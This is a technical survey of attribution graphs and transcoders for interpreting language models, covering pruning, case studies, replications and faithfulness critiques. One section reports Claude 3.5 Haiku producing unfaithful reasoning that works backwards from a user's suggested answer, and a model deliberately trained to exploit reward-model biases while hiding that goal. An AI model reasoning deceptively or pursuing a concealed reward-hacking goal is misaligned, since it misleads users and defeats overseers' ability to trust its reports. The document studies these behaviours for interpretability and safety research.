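If the target supplies half of an output node's input, the source has an influence of 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 on the output through the target. If the source also has a direct edge to the output with a weight of 0.10, its total influence is 0.42. When there are several output nodes, the method averages these totals, weighting each output token by its probability.

It then keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence. Next it scores each remaining edge by its share of its target's input, multiplied by the target's own influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

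Ameisen and colleagues compute "explained behaviour" from the edges, counting every pruned node as an error. They don't run the model with the discarded parts removed, whereas Marks and colleagues did so for their faithfulness score. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two large edges of opposite sign both count as important, even if they cancel.

How much to prune is a choice, and the paper shows four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG". Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding error nodes.

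| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### From a graph to the "DAG" diagram

This prompt gives a fairly small graph, but many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person has to label and group the latents. Latents in early layers often respond to particular words, and those in late layers often promote particular next tokens. Latents in the middle layers take more work to label. The person looks at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. The researchers found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

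They combine latents that do the same job on the prompt into a "supernode". They do this by hand because no automatic clustering method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand is partly a remedy for feature splitting. They took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them, so even a simple notion such as "say 'during'" is spread over several latents.

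The worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG" at 99% probability. Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and the three latents feed the same later nodes, so they form one supernode.

The simplified diagram has three main paths. Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote latents for saying that word's first letter in the right place. The letter latents promote latents for "say DA" and "say DAG", which raise the score of the final token. The word latents also have direct edges to the output, through attention alone. Another group of latents represents being in the middle of an acronym. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "Group" latents' activations, the probability of "DAG" fell to 1% and "ADA" became the most likely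 output.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model has to represent that the prompt already supplies its N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

The full graph is messier than the simplified diagram. In the interactive version that accompanies *Circuit Tracing*, the strongest inputs to one "say DA" latent are a "Digital" latent (0.098), an "Analytics" latent (0.083) and an error node (0.071). The largest listed input to a "say DAG" latent is negative (−0.153). It comes from a latent for the letter n at the start of a word, which the diagram doesn't show. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour such diagrams explain, because they had deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. The diagram is therefore an interpretation of the graph, and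 the completeness scores do not apply to it.

### Against per-layer transcoders and neurons

The steps after training don't require a CLT. One can build the same kind of graph from per-layer transcoders, or from the model's own neurons with every activation below some threshold set to zero. Ameisen and colleagues compared all three on 18L.

CLTs matched the original model's next token more often than per-layer transcoders did. They also had lower reconstruction error and scored higher on two automated tests of interpretability. Both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed the thresholded neurons. For the graphs, the researchers set the neuron threshold so that neurons were about as interpretable as the latents in their smallest dictionaries.

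The table gives their examples for single prompts, using ten million latents of each kind. Path length is the average number of steps from an embedding to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Path length, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
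| Completeness, "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score, same prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Shorter paths probably explain much of the difference. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence traces back to the prompt after two steps (0.8²), but only 41% after four (0.8⁴). Averaged over 260 of the filtered Pile prompts, moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs also improved the graphs more than any other change to the method.

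The Copenhagen prompt illustrates why paths are shorter in CLT graphs. The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. In many transformers the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a feature to stop it from becoming small relative to newer information. A CLT can represent this repeated amplification with first-layer latents that write to every later layer.

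But the chain may be part of how the model works. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model also works this way, the CLT graph is shorter and easier to read because it omits a real step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the CLT mechanistically unfaithful.

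Comparing equal numbers of latents also favours the CLT, which has about nine times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders on 18L. The researchers report that with equal training compute, CLTs are better on some measures and comparable on others, because they need fewer latents to reach a given level of performance. They also say that other groups could expect interesting results from per-layer transcoders, and even from neurons.

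Later work has weakened the case against neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski first reproduced the poor result on Gemma 3 4B, a more recent Google model, by keeping only the strongest neuron activations in each MLP. The reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the MLP's output, so the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average output. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the neurons they had kept. With this correction, the next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still much higher. The pattern held on other models.

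Part of the gap arose because the original test had compared trained transcoders with neurons that received no training. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. They also found that, in late layers, latents closely aligned with a single neuron accounted for more than half of all latent activations. Neurons, however, almost never picked out specific two-word phrases, while transcoder latents did so for about three-quarters of those tested. At practical levels of sparsity, graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than those built from the Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than those built from TopK transcoders.

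### Weights that hold across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To describe connections that hold for all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use the part of an edge that doesn't depend on the input. If the source acts only along the residual stream, J drops out and the fixed weight is

V_st = (Σ_{ℓ=ℓ_s}^{ℓ_t−1} d_s^ℓ) · e_t.

This is the CLT version of the product of decoder and encoder vectors that Dunefsky and colleagues used. In the earlier example, it would be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 if attention were not involved.

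However, because millions of latents share one residual stream, almost every pair has a nonzero weight between them. Many of these weights are interference, meaning that they connect latents that are never active together and so have no effect on ordinary text. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected latents that never fired together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Many of the strongest connections of a latent for saying the name of a game had no clear relation to games.

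They filter out interference by taking into account how often the two latents fire together:

V′_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is an average over the dataset. If the source has activation 2 whenever the target is active, the result is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the two are never active together, it is 0. Many more of the game latent's connections then made sense.

The correction can rank a tiny weight highly just because its two latents are often active together. It also misses inhibition, since a latent that always keeps another switched off is never active at the same time as it.

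The analysis worked better when restricted to a narrow task. The researchers took the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed latents for sums ending in 5. Outside such tasks, the researchers found the global connections mostly hard to understand, in part because the fixed weights leave out everything that passes through attention.

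## What attribution graphs found, and who repeated it

Anthropic published the method alongside ten studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to form hypotheses about how Haiku produced particular answers, then tested them by changing activations in the original model.

These examples are selected successes, which the researchers call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is their impression of how often they learned something, not a measured rate of correct explanations. As a safeguard, they labelled and grouped the latents before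 they measured the effect of any intervention.

### Two-step recall

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, "capital" latents activate latents for saying a capital, and the Texas and say-a-capital latents both feed latents for saying "Austin". The memorised link appears as direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

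Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas latents but barely affected the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

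The swap is the best evidence for the middle step, because it would not change the output of a model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The swap does not show how much that link contributes on the unaltered prompt. Some of the changes in intermediate latents are weaker evidence, because the intervention technique guarantees that they match the graph, so the researchers give most weight to the model's output.

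In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and the interpretability company Goodfire published a joint report on efforts to repeat and extend this work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same route in Gemma 2 2B, where Texas latents led to "say Austin" latents alongside shortcuts from Dallas.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended the swap to all 50 states in the same model. Their program groups latents by how they respond to a few short test prompts. For each ordered pair of states, they suppressed the first state's groups, amplified the second's, and checked whether the continuation contained the first token of the second state's capital. They then repeated the test on three other kinds of fact. The control used random latents, matched in number and layer.

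| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The figures for labelled groups count the best result from seven combinations of city, state and capital latents, including a search over intervention strengths when the default failed. The random latents had a similar search, so the large gap is real. But a swap can succeed without any intermediate state, by amplifying the capital's latents alone. The 72.8% therefore shows that the groups control the answer, but it doesn't measure how often Gemma reasons in two steps.

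### Planning a rhyme

When asked to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to the newline token before the second line, where latents for the rhyming sound activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit". The latents for those two words then fed latents for saying "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

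The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and added a latent for "green", one token position at a time. The prediction for the last word changed only when they did this at the newline. The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" latents promoted latents for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" latents produced a transition that suited "habit" instead.

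In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a latent for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions that a model must meet to count as planning:

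- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write preceding words that lead up to it.

Finding a future word in the activations is not enough to meet either condition. A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next even if it didn't, so this would not be backward planning.

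Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones plan one word ahead. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct if the word after it is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always produced "a". Switching off the latents for the planned word made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely, but amplifying random latents did not.

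For couplets, by contrast, the largest model's graphs mostly showed little planning at the start of the second line, although the model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced the latents for that sound with those from another couplet, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets the forward condition, although these latents represent a sound and not a particular word such as "rabbit".

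To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the line written under this intervention and from the original line, then had the steered model finish both. If the model had written the new line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the new line than after the original. It was equally likely to produce the rhyme after either line. Results for the larger models slightly favoured backward planning, and a few of their graphs contained latents that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

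In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the position test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, the intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt or, in one case, the token before it, and never at the newline. When the models wrote a whole line, steering at the newline made the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme.

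Jacopin calls this a stress test, not a faithful reproduction. The study chose latents by the words they promote, without tracing them through graphs, so it could have missed latents that hold a plan. A further test avoided this problem by replacing the whole residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with the residual stream from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a similar replacement to define a causally active planning site, which is a stricter standard than being able to decode the coming rhyme there.

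The newline may matter in some models and not in others of similar size. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE latent in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". This latent also fires on the newline after a couplet's first line, one of two positions where steering changes the rhyme. A similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B does not fire on newlines. These results limit how far the Haiku finding generalises, but they don't refute it. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment in full, because the model and its CLT are proprietary.

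### Unfaithful reasoning and a hidden goal

Haiku's written reasoning does not always match how it reached an answer. In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly, by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's answer and the coming multiplication.

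Suppressing the latents for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, a suggested answer did not affect the result.

The test with different suggestions is particularly convincing because it does not depend on the transcoder. For the same reason, someone who already suspected the problem could have confirmed it without a graph. The researchers did have a clear guess in advance, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the suggestion. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues proposed a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

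Marks and other researchers had trained the model used in the hidden-goal study to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training, and to keep this goal secret. Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for these biases that fired in all 100 short conversations they tested. It fired in only one when they removed the conversation format from the same texts.

One bias was a preference for ending poems with an extra verse about the task. Suppressing the bias latents lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. In answers about law schools, it also reduced how often sampled continuations told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime (from 42% to 6%) and how often they urged the user to vote (from 56% to 0%). Another bias, adding chocolate to recipes, depended mostly on other routes through the model, but suppressing the bias latents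 still changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

These interventions are good evidence that the latents influenced behaviour. They don't show that the method could find an unknown goal, because the researchers knew what the model had been trained to do. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite possibly miss an important safety-relevant computation. They say a search that finds no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

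### A known circuit described differently

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisited the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which earlier researchers had explained using the model's own neurons. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 latents and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers selected the latents with the strongest influence on the ten most likely answers, then measured which years each latent promoted for about 100 starting years.

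The neurons in the earlier study suppressed years before the starting year and promoted later ones, so their cut-off moved with the input. Some of the strongest CLT latents instead promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Others covered a narrow range, such as one that affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another that did so only for 11. One latent with no obvious use in this task promoted even numbers after odd starting years. It also fired before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

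Goodfire concludes that the CLT found relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the original study, but that these latents gave a less tidy picture. Some of the difference may have come from choosing latents from a single prompt, since the earlier study combined many prompts. The joint report suggests that sparse training also encourages narrow latents. Many latents that each handle a few starting years could produce the same answers as a few neurons with a moving cut-off, so correct answers alone don't show which description is right.

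Addition raises the same problem. In attribution graphs, the latents for adding particular last digits work like entries in a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. According to the joint report, transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometric structure because their training rewards preserving information, not geometry.

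The joint report nevertheless says that the replications reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, Hanna and Mueller found latents that help determine whether "the file" in "Because the suspect changed the file" ends a clause or begins a new one. Changing these latents changed how the model continued the sentence. But a graph of how a model adds 57 and 39 doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, error nodes had so much influence that the researchers could not trace the important circuit.

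Skip transcoders helped circuit analysis less than Paulo, one of the report's contributors, had predicted. In GPT-2, they had lower error than ordinary per-layer transcoders, but their graphs did not trace more influence back to the prompt. In Llama, they had some advantage, though cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) still did better. The contributors suspect that the skip path also carries errors forward from earlier layers. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically, even with about the same number of parameters. This partly answers the objection that the original comparison favoured CLTs.

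### From text to images

Two groups have since applied attribution graphs to models that process images. Yang and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, which takes both text and images as input. Their case studies include arithmetic from an image and an association between Mars and a space shuttle. They report that latents combining visual and semantic concepts appear only in the higher layers. But they ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the changes qualitatively, so their results are weaker evidence about the original Gemma than Anthropic's interventions are about Haiku.

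When Mazur and colleagues altered a latent in the image generator FLUX.1, they used a transcoder only for the MLP that contained it and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each of their graphs explains one latent at one denoising step, not a whole image. They inspected about 2,000 latents and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, even if the intervention later failed.

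In ten of the intervention experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which intervention had produced them. One experiment tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing latents chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target latent alone. Using the graph also destroyed the object less often than choosing latents because they were active together. The colour result held in a second version of FLUX.1, and the effect was in the same direction in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but only a vision-language model judged those two tests.

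## Whether attribution graphs show the model's own mechanism

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model exactly on one prompt even if it uses different steps. The interventions on Haiku checked selected links in selected graphs. Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on 18L to see whether the two models respond alike to internal changes.

### Perturbing both models

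"Circuit Tracing" perturbed the activations at a single token position in 18L and made the same change in its local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both. It measured the effect at each later layer by subtracting the original activations from the perturbed ones. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

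Suppose the original model's activations change by (1, 0) and the replacement model's by (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The reported figures are therefore consistent with a replacement model whose response has the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the true one.

The discrepancies grow with each further layer. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the size errors. Larger dictionaries were also slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better, so lower reconstruction error did not make the replacement more faithful. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well as the CLT did. Their error was lower after one layer but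 then grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

In another test, on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each latent in turn from the original model and measured how much the latents downstream of it changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence computed from the attribution graphs was 0.72. Few pairs of latents had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

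This figure is encouraging, but the method of intervention probably raises it. To avoid counting a cross-layer latent's effect twice, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed over a range of layers, here the latent's own layer and the next two. If the graph has a chain from A to B to C, removing A then changes B almost by construction, so some nearby pairs must agree. The real test is whether C changes too. The correlation also ignores signs, so it doesn't check whether the graph correctly shows which latents excite others and which inhibit them.

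The case studies were coarser still, because the researchers usually tried several layers for an intervention and kept the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push latents well past zero. In the "DAG" example, reversing the "say _A" group at its normal strength barely affected the answer, while reversing it at five times that strength did. That group has one latent, while the "say D_" group has six, so a weak effect is not surprising. But such experiments test whether a link exists and whether its effect is positive or negative, and provide little evidence about its size.

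Error nodes also limit the graphs. They accounted for 39% of the influence on the output in the CLT graph for the "Examiner interviews" prompt, and the problem can be much worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

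Making the replacement model match the original's predictions more closely does not necessarily improve its replacement score. In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 to match its next-token probabilities. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Removing one latent at a time

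Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, found that a CLT latent may play a role even if removing it changes nothing. They used existing CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and one of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Thousands of latents were active, but on average only about 255 in Llama and 185 in Gemma had a nonzero effect when substituted individually.

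Chen and colleagues then kept a fixed number of latents on each prompt and measured how far the restricted replacement model's predictions were from the original model's. They chose the latents either by the effect of substituting each one or by a gradient-based estimate similar to attribution patching. The table gives the KL divergence on the name task, where lower is better.

| Latents kept | Llama, single substitution | Llama, gradient | Gemma, single substitution | Gemma, gradient |
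|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

After the first 50 latents, adding more chosen by single substitution barely improved the match, while adding more chosen by gradient kept improving it. Many latents therefore matter together even if removing any one of them changes little. Chen and colleagues attributed this to redundancy and compensation by other latents. In Llama, for example, a latent for words beginning with J overlapped with one for the name "Jacob".

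It isn't clear whether this redundancy comes from the language model or from the dictionary, since feature splitting could produce several latents that substitute for one another. Either way, a null result from ablating one latent is weak evidence against an edge in the graph. Ablating latents in groups is more informative. For parameter decomposition, researchers later used a stricter test in which an adversary chooses what to ablate.

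### Right outputs from the wrong steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which a transcoder clearly learns a different mechanism from the layer it imitates. It is an informal note from Anthropic, and Olah asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. The layer returns the absolute value of each input coordinate, which two neurons per coordinate compute exactly:

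y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a latent that fires on p and writes p to the output, even though the original layer does not treat p specially. The latents for the first three coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on p, which lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active on p instead of three.

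The difference shows up on inputs close to p. Suppose the memorising latent's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which equals 1 on p. If x₃ drops to 0.5, the true output is (1, 1, 0.5). The latent's activation also drops to 0.5, so the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) if no other latent fires. Each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs here, while each output of the original layer depends on only one.

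The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, captures this. At p, the first three rows and columns of the true Jacobian have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the memorising latent, all nine entries are 1. Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. In this example the squared difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Full Jacobians would take far too much computation for a large MLP, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results takes little and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

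In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three coordinates still pointed slightly away from their correct directions. Olah doubts that an exact match is the right goal in a real network. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain small terms for those other features, even when they are irrelevant to the input. Training could also satisfy the Jacobian penalty with latents that have large weights but barely fire.

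Olah argues that transcoders can't differ too much from the model's computation, because each one has to reproduce the state of the residual stream after a single step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) loosens this constraint. It still has to reconstruct every MLP's output, but it can use latents that read the stream many layers earlier.

### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Suppose a model's first layer computes A and its second layer computes B from A. A CLT latent at the first layer can write both A and B directly. The reconstruction is correct, but the graph does not show that B depends on A.

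*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by a team of four, demonstrates this in a network with weights set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and works out whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons,

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and its second layer has one,

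i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal, g, h and i are all 0.

The team trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network learned the second step correctly, with a latent that takes only e, f, g and h as input.

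Setting e to zero between the layers in the example above distinguishes the two accounts. The original network then computes i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but the CLT's latent still writes i = 1 because it has already fired on the inputs. The team confirmed that cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Under the tanh penalty from *Circuit Tracing*, a latent that writes to one layer and has a value of 2 inside the tanh incurs a penalty of 0.96. Giving it a second decoder vector of the same norm raises that value to 2√2, or about 2.83, and the penalty to 0.99. That is an increase of about 0.03, whereas activating a separate latent in the second layer would add another 0.96.

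The shortcut needs a bigger dictionary as the problem grows. A network that checks ten pairs in the same way needs 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, while a lookup table needs a latent for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs that give a true answer. The team accepts that such tables may be infeasible for much of what a real model does, and Haiku's CLT represented Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin.

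The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, the team's CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers in every layer. Dearstyne and Maher, two members of the team, compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B and found that every layer contributed a similar amount to the output with per-layer transcoders, while nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with a CLT. However, a CLT that correctly merged long chains of copies would also shift attribution to early layers, because the graph assigns everything a latent writes to the layer where it reads.

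The team compared the two kinds of graph in most detail on the text of the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, latents for words about selling combine with latents that continue lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these latents and looked like pure memorisation from the first two layers.

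The steering result is strong evidence that the verb-list latents aren't an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The team concedes that it doesn't show which graph is closer to Gemma's mechanism, and the abstract listed at ICML 2026 calls the evidence from language models preliminary. The perturbation tests on 18L also only weakly support the idea that per-layer transcoders are more faithful, because the per-layer transcoders and the CLT predicted the direction of later changes about equally well.

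One reader of the team's post also suggested that the CLT had missed a feature in the licence example. The team replied that the penalty makes such misses systematic. Another reader said that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test on values other than +1 and −1. The team welcomed the test but considered this criterion too weak, because two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different procedures. Anyone who wants to know whether a model reasoned or recalled needs to know which procedure it used.

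The team's preferred fix is to sum the norms of a latent's decoder vectors in the penalty, instead of joining the vectors and taking a single norm. A commenter who tried this on Qwen-3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. This may be because of the tanh. In the example above, summing the norms gives 4 inside the tanh, which raises the penalty only from 0.99 to just under 1. A cruder fix, limiting each latent to the next few layers, would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed to train the CLT, but a latent could still skip a step within its window.

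### Attention and inactive latents

Both kinds of graph treat attention patterns as given. For a version of the Aunt Sally prompt, Haiku's graph has edges from latents for "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention picked out this word because it followed "Aunt". Earlier methods could find this kind of attention mechanism in much smaller models.

The omission matters more when nobody can guess what was left out. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that fires on tokens following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three latents by hand that seem to fire on correct options, and interventions showed that they were crucial. How these latents direct attention to the right letter is still partly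 conjecture.

Attention scores can be split up in a similar way to latent activations. A head's score for reading from one position to another is the product of a query vector, computed from the residual stream at the reading position, and a key vector, computed from the stream at the other. Write the first stream vector as a sum of latent directions u_i with activations a_i, and the second as a sum of directions v_j with activations b_j. Leaving out errors and a constant scale, the score is

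Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j),

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of latents. In the Aunt Sally prompt, one could be "this word is Aunt" at the reading position, and the other "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". If their activations are 2 and 1.5 and the fixed factor in brackets is 0.8, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score.

Ameisen and colleagues outlined this approach, and Kamath and colleagues extended it in July 2025 to trace attention scores to pairs of latents. Lindsey and colleagues reported that, as of August 2025, nobody had reproduced the extension on an open model.

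Explaining attention through pairs of latents is difficult partly because there are so many pairs. With 100 active latents at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions it compares. Several heads may also perform a function together, so the pairs for any one head can be misleading. Attention depends on the scores for all available positions, which the model converts into shares that sum to 1, so a pair that raises every score equally doesn't change attention. The explanation also omits any part of the residual stream that the latents fail to reconstruct.

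Inactive latents can also be part of a mechanism. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people or facts switch them off. When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, it matters that the "can't answer" latents are inactive, but the graph includes only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This requires a researcher to think of the right comparison, so the method loses some of its advantage for finding unexpected mechanisms.

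### Neurons as a reference

A graph built from the model's own neurons avoids one source of unfaithfulness, because its units are parts of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* claims in its title that such circuits can be small, but most neurons in ordinary models are hard to interpret.

In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues also studied neuron circuits in their Sparse Transformer, a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. In an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

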